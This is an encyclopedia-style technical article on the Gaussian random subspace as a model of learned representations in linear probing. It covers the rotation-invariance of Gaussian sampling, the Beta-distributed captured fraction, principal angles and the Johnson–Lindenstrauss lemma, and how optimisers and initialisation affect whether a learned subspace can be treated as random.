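# The Gaussian random subspace as a model of learned representations in linear probing

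## Representations, linear probes and the subspace a probe reads

The Gaussian random subspace is a mathematical model of where a neural network represents information. It is used in the theory of linear probing, in which researchers fit a linear classifier or regression to the internal activity of a trained, unchanged network to find out what that activity encodes. The model assumes that the activity relevant to a given question occupies a few dimensions out of many, and that the orientation of those dimensions is random. This turns hard questions about geometry into short calculations. But training shapes a network to fit its data, so the orientation may not be random, and the assumption needs checking wherever someone relies on it.

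A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, one per unit. The list at a given layer is the input's representation at that layer. A representation with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the ambient space. In the base version of BERT, an early transformer language model, d is 768.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe multiplies the representation by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each score, and converts the scores into class probabilities. Training changes only the probe's weights and constants, not the network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of such probes fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block, with almost no increases along the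 way. Probing can also adapt a pretrained network to a new task with little compute. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that on test data unlike the training data, linear probes averaged 66 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for retraining the whole network.

A good probe score shows that a property can be recovered from the activations. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the score does not show whether the network uses that property.

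### What a probe can and cannot see

Suppose a layer has three units, and the positivity of a film review equals 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The target direction is then w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its inner product with the activation vector gives the positivity score. A review with activations (2, 1, 5) scores 2.0. Changing the activations to (2, 1, −5) or (2.8, 0.4, 5) leaves the score at 2.0, because both changes are perpendicular to w. The probe therefore reads only a one-dimensional subspace, the line through w, which combines the first two units.

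A linear probe that chooses among K classes reads at most K − 1 directions, because its choice depends only on the differences between class scores, and K − 1 directions are enough to determine those. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, a 2025 paper, applies this to a probe that picks one of 11 positions in a text. The probe reads at most ten directions of a representation with at least 1,024 dimensions, and removing everything else in the representation would not change its predictions.

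That bound concerns the probe. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) measured how many dimensions the property itself needs. They projected word representations from BERT and an older model, ELMo, into spaces of increasing dimension, and recorded the smallest dimension at which a probe came within five percentage points of its best accuracy. Labels for parts of speech and for grammatical relations needed ten dimensions or fewer, while arbitrarily assigned labels often needed 256. Their main probes were small nonlinear networks, so the result is more about where the information lies than about how easily a linear probe extracts it. Linear probes did slightly worse. The subspaces also did not line up with individual units, since probes that could only select units, without mixing them, needed more than half of them.

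The relevant subspace is the k-dimensional subspace that carries the features under study. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that such a subspace exists in a deep nonlinear system because of the architecture. Transformers pass information between parts through linear maps, and a linear map ignores every change perpendicular to its weights, so any property that travels through it must sit in a subspace that those weights fix for all contexts. As a check, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. The argument nearly restates the definition of linear readout, and it establishes that a subspace exists but not how it is oriented.

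The direction along which a network writes a feature can differ from the direction along which a probe should read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this point formally. Suppose a layer writes feature p along (1, 0, 0) and feature q along (0.6, 0.8, 0). A probe that reads p along (1, 0, 0) also picks up some of q. Reading along (1, −0.75, 0) cancels q exactly and still returns p. If all writing and reading vectors must have length one, then as the error goes to zero, each feature's reading and writing directions become the same, and different features become orthogonal.

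### Why the location matters

In the film review example, the plane of the first and third units contains 0.36 of the squared length of w, which is the plane's captured fraction. If the three activations are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best probe with access only to this plane predicts 0.6 times the first activation and leaves a mean squared error of 0.64, out of a total variance of 1. A probe with access to the plane of the first and second units instead would make no error. Both planes have the same dimension, so the difference in error comes from their angles to w.

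If we keep the unhelpful plane but change the data so that the first two activations have a correlation of 0.9, the first is a good substitute for the missing second. The error drops to about 0.12 out of a variance of 1.86, even though the captured fraction is still 0.36. So the error depends on both how the subspace lies relative to the target and how the data spread across the ambient space.

Kumar and colleagues give a related example in two dimensions. All training inputs lie along the horizontal axis, and the frozen features keep a single slanted direction. The probe can only rescale that direction, so it does this until the horizontal component matches the target's. The probe then fits the training data perfectly at almost any slant. Errors appear only on inputs off the axis, and their size depends on the angle between the frozen direction and the target.

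For a larger setting, *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact error of a probe trained on directions taken from an earlier, unlabelled dataset. That dataset and the probe's training data each have one direction of unusually high variance. The error depends on the sample sizes, the noise, the strength of these two directions, and three cosines: one between the two directions, and one between the target and each of them.

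Those numbers are unknown until someone trains the network and picks the property. To make a prediction before then, a theorist can treat them as free parameters, as Njaradi and colleagues do, or put a probability distribution on the subspace and average over it. The uniform distribution is the natural first choice because it favours no orientation. Under it, a k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so a random plane in the three-unit example would capture on average two thirds of the squared length of w. The span of k vectors with independent Gaussian entries has this distribution, which is why the model is called Gaussian.

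### Three meanings of "random"

A random subspace is different from random activations, although both often involve Gaussian numbers. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) simulated representations as u = Bz, which separates the two. The matrix B has d rows and k perpendicular columns of length one, oriented uniformly at random, and it determines which subspace the representations occupy. The vector z starts out as k independent Gaussian numbers, redrawn for every input, and it determines where in that subspace each input lands. Either can be random without the other. For example, Gaussian activations can fill a subspace aligned with the first k units, and activations in a randomly oriented subspace can form tight clusters.

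Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that a network should aim for representations with an isotropic Gaussian distribution, meaning equal variance in every direction, when the property a probe will predict is not yet known. They prove that, compared with equal variances, unequal variances give a regularised probe a larger bias on some target and increase the variance of an unregularised probe's weights. They therefore add a penalty to training that pushes representations toward the isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari reply that the argument about bias covers only the worst case over all targets, and that unequal variances can suit the structure of natural targets. They also found that, in batches of 256, the penalty did not distinguish simulated representations confined to 48 of 64 dimensions from fully Gaussian ones, and that representations trained with it had an effective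 dimension far below d.

A weaker assumption is that activations are Gaussian with the same covariance as the real ones, so their variances can be unequal. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) tested this on preprocessed real datasets with a target direction drawn at random. The training loss agreed with the Gaussian formula, but the test error agreed only under some kinds of preprocessing. Even when both agreed, the target was random, unlike a property such as whether a review is positive.

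"Random features", as distinct from a random subspace, are the activations of an untrained network. The weights are random, but the activations are a nonlinear function of the input, and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) emphasises that linear probes can decode a good deal from them. This does not imply anything about the orientation of a relevant subspace.

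### Three jobs for a random subspace

The least controversial use of random projection is compression. Some layers are too large to probe directly. Alain and Bengio mention early layers of the image network Inception v3 that have a few million activations each. A random projection shrinks them with little computation. The justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Swift and Psounis (2026) summarize in *RAPID*: any set of points in a high-dimensional space fits into a smaller one with all pairwise distances approximately preserved. They used random projections to shrink a large model's activations so that a smaller model could learn to imitate them. Benchmark averages were nearly the same as with learned projections, 0.2621 against 0.2622 for one pair of Gemma models. But that pair did no better than guessing on one of the four tests, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so the similar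 averages are weak evidence about how much the projection preserved.

*LOCKR* (2026), a system for catching errors in language models that write by gradual refinement, also projects each activation vector to 128 dimensions with a matrix of random signs before training its detector. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) projects to 64 dimensions using a Gaussian matrix whose columns have been made perpendicular. It calls the result a "computational sketch" and does not suggest that the original activations are 64-dimensional. Its ranking of layers stayed stable at larger sizes and in the full space. In all these cases the researchers draw the subspace without looking at the data, so the procedure guarantees that the subspace is independent of the data.

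Experimenters also use random subspaces as a chance baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the directions a probe has found, measures how much the model's performance drops, and compares this with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. This comparison needs care because removing random directions can itself do substantial damage. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), erasing up to 256 directions found by probes reduced two small language models' performance on a parity task by 71 and 89 percent, while erasing random subspaces of 256 dimensions reduced it by 2 and 1 percent. On a bracket-matching task, the random erasure alone reduced performance by 42 percent, because 256 directions were a third of the layer. A single random draw can also be unreliable. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), keeping as few as three random directions sometimes matched the full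 model's accuracy and sometimes fell far short of it.

Other baselines compare geometry directly. Bell's *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) divides the share of variation a subspace captures by k/d, the share expected of a random subspace. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), Park, Pyun and Jo fitted one probe to the correct answer and another to the answer the model would give, then measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by the two probes' weights. Random subspaces of the same size are about 88.7 degrees apart on average. The learned subspaces were 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and approached 90 degrees in the late layers. A chance baseline requires no assumptions about how the network was trained, but it can be a poor comparison if any subspace fitted to real data would beat it.

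Proofs use a random subspace as a generative assumption about what a network has learned, and that assumption can be false. In Njaradi and colleagues' model, pretraining keeps the directions of highest variance in the unlabelled data and adds uniformly random directions only when the representation has more dimensions than there are unlabelled examples. Other analyses make the entire relevant subspace random. This agrees with Hernandez and Andreas's observation of subspaces with no special relation to individual units, but their finding concerns only the coordinate axes. A subspace can look arbitrary relative to those axes and still align with the target or with the directions in which the data vary most.

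Whether assuming a uniformly random subspace gives the right answer for learned representations depends on the calculation. Some calculations require the subspace to be unrelated only to the coordinate axes, while others also require it to be unrelated to the target and the data.

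## How a Gaussian matrix gives a uniformly random subspace

The columns of a d × k matrix G with independent standard normal entries (mean 0, variance 1) span a random subspace of the d-dimensional ambient space. Each column is a random vector in that space. If k is at most d, the columns are linearly independent with probability one, so the subspace has dimension k.

The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns the columns of G into perpendicular axes for the subspace. It scales the first column to length one. Then, for each later column in turn, it subtracts the components along the axes already found and scales the remainder to length one. The resulting axes are the columns of a matrix U with the same span as G. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace, and the captured fraction of a unit vector w is wᵀPw.

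In the film review layer with three units and target direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), suppose the two random columns are (1, −0.5, 1) and (1.4, 0.8, −0.1). Scaling the first to unit length gives (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The second has a component of 0.6 along this axis, and removing it leaves (1, 1, −0.5), which scales to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). The inner products of w with the two axes are 0.133 and 0.933. Their squares add up to 0.89, so this particular plane captures 89 percent of the squared length of w.

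Numerical libraries do the same job with QR decomposition, which factors G into U times an upper-triangular matrix R. The factorisation is not unique, because flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching row of R leaves the product unchanged. Mezzadri's *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* shows that the way a library chooses among the factorisations can bias U. He drew 10,000 complex 50-by-50 matrices with a standard routine, and their eigenvalues were spread unevenly around the unit circle, whereas those of uniformly random matrices would be spread evenly. For real matrices, Dzahini and Wild's *Direct search for stochastic optimization in random subspaces* (2024) gives the usual correction, which multiplies each column of U by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of R. The correction is unnecessary when only the subspace is needed, since flipping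 a column's sign does not change the span.

### Why the result is uniform

A distribution over subspaces is uniform if rotating or reflecting the ambient space does not change it. The probability density of G is proportional to exp(−½ × the sum of its squared entries). Multiplying G by a rotation or reflection R preserves the length of every column, and therefore this sum. It also preserves volume, so RG has the same distribution as G. The column span of RG is the column span of G transformed by R, so the random subspace has the same distribution before and after the transformation and is therefore uniform.

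The Haar measure is the only distribution over k-dimensional subspaces that no rotation changes. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, states this as a standard fact and gives the span of k Gaussian vectors as a way to sample from it. The proof assumes that a uniform distribution over rotations exists. If we draw a subspace from any rotation-invariant distribution and then apply a uniformly random rotation, the result still follows the original distribution. Any k-dimensional subspace can be rotated onto any other, so the distribution of the result doesn't depend on the starting subspace. Every rotation-invariant distribution is therefore the one we get by applying a uniformly random rotation to the span of the first k units.

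### Why the entries are Gaussian

Entries drawn from other distributions usually make some orientations more likely than others. In two dimensions, a column of random signs always spans one of the two diagonals. A column with entries uniform between −1 and 1 can point in any direction, but it is twice as likely to point near a diagonal as near an axis, because the square it is drawn from extends further towards its corners.

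The normal distribution is the only one that combines independent entries with rotation invariance. Independence makes the density a product of functions of the individual entries, and invariance makes it depend only on the sum of their squares. Only an exponential turns a sum into a product, so the density must be an exponential of that sum, which is the Gaussian formula. Without independent entries, other choices are possible, such as columns drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. These give the same distribution of spans, but Gaussian entries are the easiest to generate and calculate with.

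Two kinds of random subspace can capture the same share of w on average but differ greatly in how much that share varies between draws. *A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (Kozak, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compares uniformly random subspaces with subspaces spanned by k randomly selected coordinates. If w lies along a single coordinate, the selection captures all of w when it includes that coordinate, which happens with probability k/d, and none of w otherwise. The average share is k/d, the same as for a uniformly random subspace, but with k = 64 and d = 4096 the standard deviation is 0.124, about 45 times that of a uniformly random subspace. For the same w and dimensions, the share captured using a matrix of random signs varies less than for a uniformly random subspace and is almost the same on every draw.

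### How much of a fixed direction the subspace captures

By symmetry, the captured fraction wᵀPw averages k/d for every unit vector w. Let M be the average of the projector P over all draws. Rotating every subspace by R turns M into RMRᵀ but does not change the distribution of subspaces, so RMRᵀ = M. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation, so M is one of these. The diagonal entries of any projector onto k dimensions add up to k, so M is k/d times the identity, and the average of wᵀPw is wᵀMw = k/d.

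Kozak and colleagues use this in optimisation, where a full gradient (the direction in which a function rises fastest) may require too much computation. They project the gradient onto a random subspace and multiply by d/k, which gives an estimate that is correct on average.

The full distribution is also known exactly. Li (2026), in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy*, needed it for a problem in geometry and gives a short proof. Only the relative position of w and the subspace matters, so one can hold the subspace fixed as the span of the first k coordinates and let w point in a uniformly random direction. Such a direction is a vector z of d independent standard normals divided by its length. The captured fraction is then

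(z₁² + … + z_k²) / (z₁² + … + z_d²).

This has the form X/(X + Y), where X and Y are independent sums of k and d − k squared normals, so it follows a Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2) distribution. Its mean is k/d, and the dissertation *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* gives its variance as k(d − k) / (d²(d/2 + 1)).

For the random plane in the three-unit example, the captured share has a standard deviation of 0.30, so a particular plane's share can be far from the average of two thirds. For a layer with d = 4096 and k = 64, the mean is 64/4096 = 0.0156 and the standard deviation is about 0.0027. About 95 percent of draws fall between 0.0105 and 0.0215, and about three in 10,000 capture less than half the average share.

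As d grows, the standard deviation of the captured fraction goes to zero, but if k stays fixed, the mean shrinks just as fast. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation is roughly √(2/k) times the mean, or 18 percent of the mean for k = 64, whether the ambient space has 4,096 dimensions or a million. Reducing the spread relative to the mean requires a larger k.

Dzahini and Wild reach a similar conclusion from a general theorem about high-dimensional spheres. If a function on the sphere changes by no more than the distance its input moves, the chance that it deviates from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−ηdt²) for some fixed constant η, so the function is nearly constant when d is large. The length of the projection of w is such a function, and in the example it is about 0.125, give or take 0.011. Dzahini and Wild use the theorem to show that the subspace dimension needed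 to preserve one vector's length with a given accuracy and probability, after rescaling the projection, does not depend on d.

By Li's formula, the average of 1 divided by the captured fraction is (d − 2)/(k − 2). In the example this is 66.0, whereas 1 divided by the average fraction is 64. For k = 1 or 2 the average is infinite, because such small subspaces are too often nearly perpendicular to w.

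All these results require w to be independent of the subspace. A construction in *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (Ghosh, Ng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on this. It combines a chosen guidance vector v, which points roughly along the gradient, with a uniformly random subspace perpendicular to v. In the running example, this means one chosen direction and 63 random ones. The combined subspace captures all of v. For a vector whose squared cosine with v is 0.1, it captures 0.114 of the squared length on average, about seven times the 0.0156 captured by a fully random subspace.

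If v is itself uniformly random, the combined subspace is uniform too. An observer who saw only its position relative to the coordinate axes could not distinguish it from the span of a Gaussian matrix, however many draws they saw, even though it always contains v.

### The angle between two random directions

With k = 1, the subspace is a line and the captured fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between w and that line. This fraction averages 1/d, and the cosine is positive or negative with equal probability, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Probability Tools for Sequential Random Projection* (2024) gives the cosine's exact distribution, which is that of 2B − 1, where B is a Beta variable with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. *Subspace clustering without knowing the number of clusters* (2019) describes the angle as nearly normal in high dimensions, centered at 90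 degrees with a variance of 1/(d − 2) in squared radians.

For d = 4096, the typical cosine between two independent Gaussian columns is 1/64 = 0.0156, and the angle between them is typically within 0.9 degrees of a right angle. (The typical cosine equals the fraction captured by the 64-dimensional subspace only because 64 is the square root of 4096.) The columns are almost perpendicular before any Gram–Schmidt step, so Ghosh and colleagues note that one could skip that step, reducing the work from the order of dk² operations to dk.

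### The angles between two random subspaces

Two subspaces of more than one dimension have several principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has none left. In practice, one multiplies the transpose of one subspace's matrix of perpendicular axes by the other's matrix. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the principal angles. The overlap is the sum of the squared cosines, which equals the sum of the product's squared entries. Li and Gu (2017), in *Restricted Isometry Property of Gaussian Random Projection for Finite Set of Subspaces*, call the square root of the overlap the affinity.

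A random subspace of dimension k has an average overlap of km/d with any subspace of dimension m, random or fixed, that is chosen independently of it. The second subspace is spanned by m perpendicular unit vectors. The first captures an average of k/d of each vector's squared length, and the overlap is the sum of these m fractions. Two independent random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space therefore have an average overlap of 64 × 64/4096 = 1, out of a maximum of 64. The overlap varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

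The closest pair of directions is much closer than this average suggests. Aubrun derives how the principal angles spread out when all the dimensions grow and the ratios k/d and m/d approach fixed values α and β. The squared cosines fill an interval whose upper end is

(√(α(1 − β)) + √(β(1 − α)))².

When k = m and α is at most one half, the largest cosine in the limit is 2√(α(1 − α)). In the example, α is 1/64, so the limit is 0.248, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. A pair of directions chosen in advance, one from each subspace, would have a cosine of around 0.016. Searching both subspaces for the best match raises the cosine about fifteenfold, even though the subspaces are unrelated.

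Aubrun's theorem describes the overall distribution of the angles, so a few angles could lie outside the interval without contradicting it. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, deals with the largest cosine directly. He studies canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most highly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. If the data are independent Gaussian noise, each set of variables spans a uniformly random subspace, the number of observations is the ambient dimension, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles. Johnstone shows that, after centring and scaling, the logarithm of c²/(1 − c²), where c is the largest cosine, approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which also describes the largest eigenvalue of a large random symmetric matrix.

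Johnstone's formulas give the largest cosine in the example a mean of about 0.241, slightly below the limiting value, and a standard deviation of 0.006. The approximation also works well in much smaller cases. Johnstone simulated 10,000 draws in a setting equivalent to two 50-dimensional subspaces of a 150-dimensional space, and 95.3 percent of the draws fell below the predicted 95th percentile.

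The separation between two random subspaces depends heavily on the share of the ambient space they fill. In the table, both subspaces have 64 dimensions and d varies.

| Ambient dimension d | Mean captured fraction | Its standard deviation | Mean overlap | Largest cosine (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.500 | 0.062 | 32 | 1.00 |
| 768 | 0.083 | 0.014 | 5.3 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.0027 | 1 | 0.25 |
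| 16,384 | 0.0039 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Two independent random subspaces, of dimensions k and m, are nearly orthogonal only when both k and m are small compared with the dimension d of the whole space. In a 768-dimensional layer, like BERT's, two such 64-dimensional subspaces contain directions only about 56 degrees apart. When each subspace has half the dimensions of the space, Aubrun finds that the principal angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, so some pairs of directions almost coincide. If k + m exceeds d, the subspaces must share at least k + m − d dimensions.

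### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Projecting a vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space usually shrinks its length by a factor of about √(k/d), so multiplying by √(d/k) approximately restores it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all the distances within a set of points. The version that Dzahini and Wild quote takes N fixed points, an error ε, and a uniformly random subspace whose dimension k is a constant times (log N)/ε². With high probability, every squared distance between two projected and rescaled points is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the original. The formula for k does not depend on d.

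The proof applies the one-vector result to the difference between each pair of points. The probability that a single squared distance is off by more than ε falls exponentially in kε². There are fewer than N² pairs, so a k of order (log N)/ε² is enough to make it unlikely that any squared distance is off by more than ε.

The constants matter in practice. Li and Gu give 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) as a sufficient dimension. For 1,000 points, this is 332 dimensions at an error of 50 percent and about 5,900 at an error of 10 percent. The second figure exceeds the 4,096 dimensions of the example, so the formula allows no compression there. In 64 dimensions, a typical squared distance is off by about 18 percent, but 1,000 points in general position form 499,500 pairs, and roughly 3,000 of those should be off by more than half.

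In general, no other method needs a much smaller dimension than a Gaussian matrix does. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, prove that, for nearly all values of ε of interest, some sets of N points need a dimension of order log N/ε² under any map, including nonlinear ones. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settles the remaining cases by showing that the required dimension is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, N − 1 and log(2 + ε²N)/ε². This improves on a Gaussian matrix when the permitted error is very small for the number of points. Jain builds a linear map by a random walk that adjusts to the given points, so the map does not use a uniformly random subspace.

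The lemma covers a finite set of points fixed before the random subspace is drawn. It cannot hold for every point, because projecting from 4,096 to 64 dimensions sends a 4,032-dimensional subspace to zero, and any two activation vectors that differ only within that subspace become identical. Someone who chooses the points after seeing the random subspace can therefore make the distortion as large as they like.

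In the example, the projection discards about 98 percent of each vector's squared length. Distances are still preserved because the loss is nearly uniform and rescaling makes up for it. If the target direction w is a fixed direction in the ambient space, the subspace still contains only about 1.6 percent of its squared length. The lemma does not cover how this loss affects a probe.

Small deviations from perpendicular are also hard to preserve. After projection to 64 dimensions and rescaling, the inner product of two perpendicular unit vectors typically has a magnitude around 0.125, so a true cosine of 0.05 can't be distinguished from noise. Similarly, two perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of zero, but a Gaussian projection to 64 dimensions turns them into two independent random subspaces with an average overlap of 25/64, or 0.39. Li and Gu prove that distances between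 subspaces stay nearly the same when the subspaces' dimension is small enough compared with the dimension after projection.

The guarantee also does not apply to a subspace that training has fitted to data, which may preserve some distances far better than a random subspace would and reduce others to zero.

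## The symmetry argument and where training breaks it

Two arguments support treating the relevant subspace as uniformly random. First, many calculations depend only on the angles between the subspace and the target direction, so it doesn't matter which of the two is random. Second, networks start from random weights, and some training methods preserve the symmetry of the initial weight distribution. Both arguments hold under the right conditions, but neither implies that a trained network's relevant subspace is independent of the target.

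### Exchanging a random subspace for a random target

Li derived the Beta distribution by treating the target as random instead of the subspace. This works because the captured fraction depends only on the relative position of the subspace and the target.

The error of a trained probe also depends on the data and the fitting procedure, so the exchange needs two further conditions. The first is that the estimator commutes with rotations, meaning that rotating every activation vector by R also rotates the fitted weights by R and so leaves every prediction the same. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, meets this condition. If the rows of X are the training activations and y holds the labels, the ridge weights are (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Replacing X with XRᵀ turns them into R(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Least squares also meets the condition if it takes the shortest solution when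 several fit equally well. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, does not, because a rotation can change that sum.

The second condition is that rotations do not change the distribution of the activations, which is true of isotropic Gaussian activations. Equal variances alone are enough for calculations that use only means and covariances, such as the error of the best possible linear probe. When both conditions hold, rotating the relevant subspace onto the first k coordinates does not change the distribution of the probe's error.

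The exchange fails when the variances are unequal. Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated units with variances 10, 1 and 1, and the target is a uniformly random unit vector. The best probe restricted to the plane of the first two units has an average squared error of 0.33. With a uniformly random plane, the average over the same targets is 0.64. The fixed plane does better because it contains the high-variance unit, and randomising the target does not remove that advantage.

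Learning theorists use the exchange to prove limits on algorithms. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) starts from the fact that a rotation invariant algorithm performs equally well on a target w and on any rotated copy of it. The algorithm therefore can't perform better on a particular target than the best algorithm does in a model that gives every direction equal weight.

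*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) derives a bound of this kind for d perpendicular training inputs. After an algorithm has seen n of them, its average loss over all d is at least (1 − n/d)c, where c is a lower bound on the loss for each unseen input. For least squares, n/d is exactly the fraction of the target's squared length that lies in the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the seen inputs, if the target depends on a single coordinate and all input entries are 1 or −1. The formula for a random subspace therefore holds here even though neither the inputs nor the target is random.

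### A random subspace that contains the target

A subspace can be uniformly random and still always contain the target, as in Ghosh and colleagues' construction with a random guidance vector. More generally, applying the same uniformly random rotation to a subspace and a target makes the subspace's orientation uniformly random but leaves the angle between the two unchanged. A uniformly random subspace can therefore capture any fraction of the target, from zero to one.

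Theories of feature learning often place the target inside the subspace. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) studies labels that depend on only a few of the d input coordinates, as a model of data in which a hidden low-dimensional space determines the labels. With isotropic Gaussian data and a learner that commutes with rotations, it makes no difference whether the hidden space consists of the first few coordinates or has a random orientation, because the target rotates with the subspace.

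Drawing the subspace independently of the target is a much stronger assumption. On average, an independent subspace captures only k/d of the squared length of w, whereas one that contains w captures all of it. Independence would mean that the property the probe predicts had no effect on where training placed the relevant features, which is doubtful when fitting the training data required that property.

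A proof that begins with a "Haar-random subspace" could be making either assumption, but you can usually tell which from how it defines the target w. If the proof sets w = Ua, where the columns of U form an orthogonal basis for the subspace and a is a vector of k coefficients, then the subspace contains the target. If the proof fixes w first and then draws U, the subspace and the target are independent.

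### What random initialisation guarantees

Suppose a layer's activations are h = Ax and the next layer computes y = Bh, where A and B are weight matrices. For any rotation matrix R, replacing A with RA and B with BRᵀ rotates the representation of every input by R and leaves every output y the same. If the entries of each weight matrix start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the rotated starting weights are exactly as likely as the originals.

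Gradient descent preserves this relationship. At the rotated weights, the gradient for A is R times the original gradient, and the gradient for B rotates in the same way. The second network is therefore still a rotated copy of the first after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves this for models that use a product of two matrices.

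Every trained representation is therefore as likely as any rotated copy of it. If a researcher chooses a subspace by a rule that does not refer to individual units, such as taking the span of the average activations for k topics, that subspace is uniformly distributed across training runs.

In the input space, by contrast, the data have a fixed orientation. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, consider running gradient descent on the same regression problem in two coordinate systems. If the starting weights match after the change of coordinates, so do the solutions. The learned direction therefore rotates with the data, but this does not make it random. If the regression has a unique solution, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the same direction from every starting point.

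The symmetry argument for hidden layers depends on the optimiser. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves that gradient descent with momentum gives the same result in every orthonormal basis, even with weight decay and a cap on the gradient's length. The same holds for Muon and Shampoo, two optimisers that treat a layer's weights as a whole matrix. Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, lacks this property because it scales each coordinate's step separately.

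The way a network's weights are parameterized can also break the rotational symmetry of training. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) considers a network that replaces each input weight with a product of two trainable weights. The network can still compute the same functions, but gradient descent on the two factors no longer commutes with rotations of the input.

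### Angles within one network

Initialisation applies the same random rotation to the whole representation. Suppose the subspace carrying sentiment coincides with the directions of highest variance in every training run. The symmetry argument still holds, so the subspace is uniformly random across runs, but its relationship to the data is the same in every run.

A probe's target direction w also rotates, because it is a direction in the network's own representation. If one run has target w and relevant subspace S, the run rotated by R has target Rw and relevant subspace RS, and the subspace captures the same fraction of the target in both runs. We therefore can't infer anything about the size of that fraction from the symmetry of training.

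The symmetry argument does support treating the learned subspace as independent of anything fixed outside the run, such as a particular unit or a subspace from a separately initialised network, provided the two subspaces are not aligned before they are compared. It also makes it reasonable to check the coordinate axes for signs that training was not rotationally symmetric.

Within one network, related features do not behave like independent draws. Saurez and colleagues compared the activation for a class name such as "France" with average activations for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They did this separately for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. In Llama 3 8B, the class name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86 to 98 percent of heads, depending on the dataset.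 If the directions were independent, this would happen in about half of the heads.

Hernandez and Andreas also found that, in many layers, the subspace that carries part of speech contains a smaller one, with roughly half as many dimensions, that is enough to tell types of noun or types of verb apart. Two independent subspaces of dimensions 10 and 5 would have an average overlap of only 0.065 in BERT's 768-dimensional space, whereas a nested pair has an overlap of 5. Some nesting is unavoidable, since anything that identifies every part of speech also identifies the types of noun, but assuming independent subspaces would still give the wrong overlap for such pairs.

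### What weaker symmetries imply

Training that lacks full rotational symmetry may still treat all units alike, or treat positive and negative activations alike. The table lists what each symmetry requires and what it implies for a fixed direction w. The requirements come from Abbe and Boix-Adserà, Li and colleagues, and Singh. The architecture must also have the same symmetry.

| Symmetry | Starting weights, drawn independently | Optimisers that preserve it | Captured fraction of a fixed w |
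|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of units | Any common distribution | Adam, AdaGrad, gradient descent | Averages k/d if w is a single unit |
| Permutations and sign flips | Symmetric about zero | Adam, AdaGrad, gradient descent | Averages k/d for every w |
| All rotations | Gaussian with mean zero | Gradient descent with momentum, Muon, Shampoo | Averages k/d and has the Beta distribution |

The k/d average holds whenever flipping the sign of a unit or swapping two units leaves the distribution unchanged, which is a weaker condition than full rotational symmetry. Let M again be the average of the projector P over all draws. Flipping the sign of unit i changes the sign of every off-diagonal entry in row i of M. Since the flip does not change the distribution, those entries are zero. Swapping units shows that the diagonal entries are all equal, and they add up to k, so M is k/d times the identity.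 The average overlap with a fixed m-dimensional subspace is still km/d.

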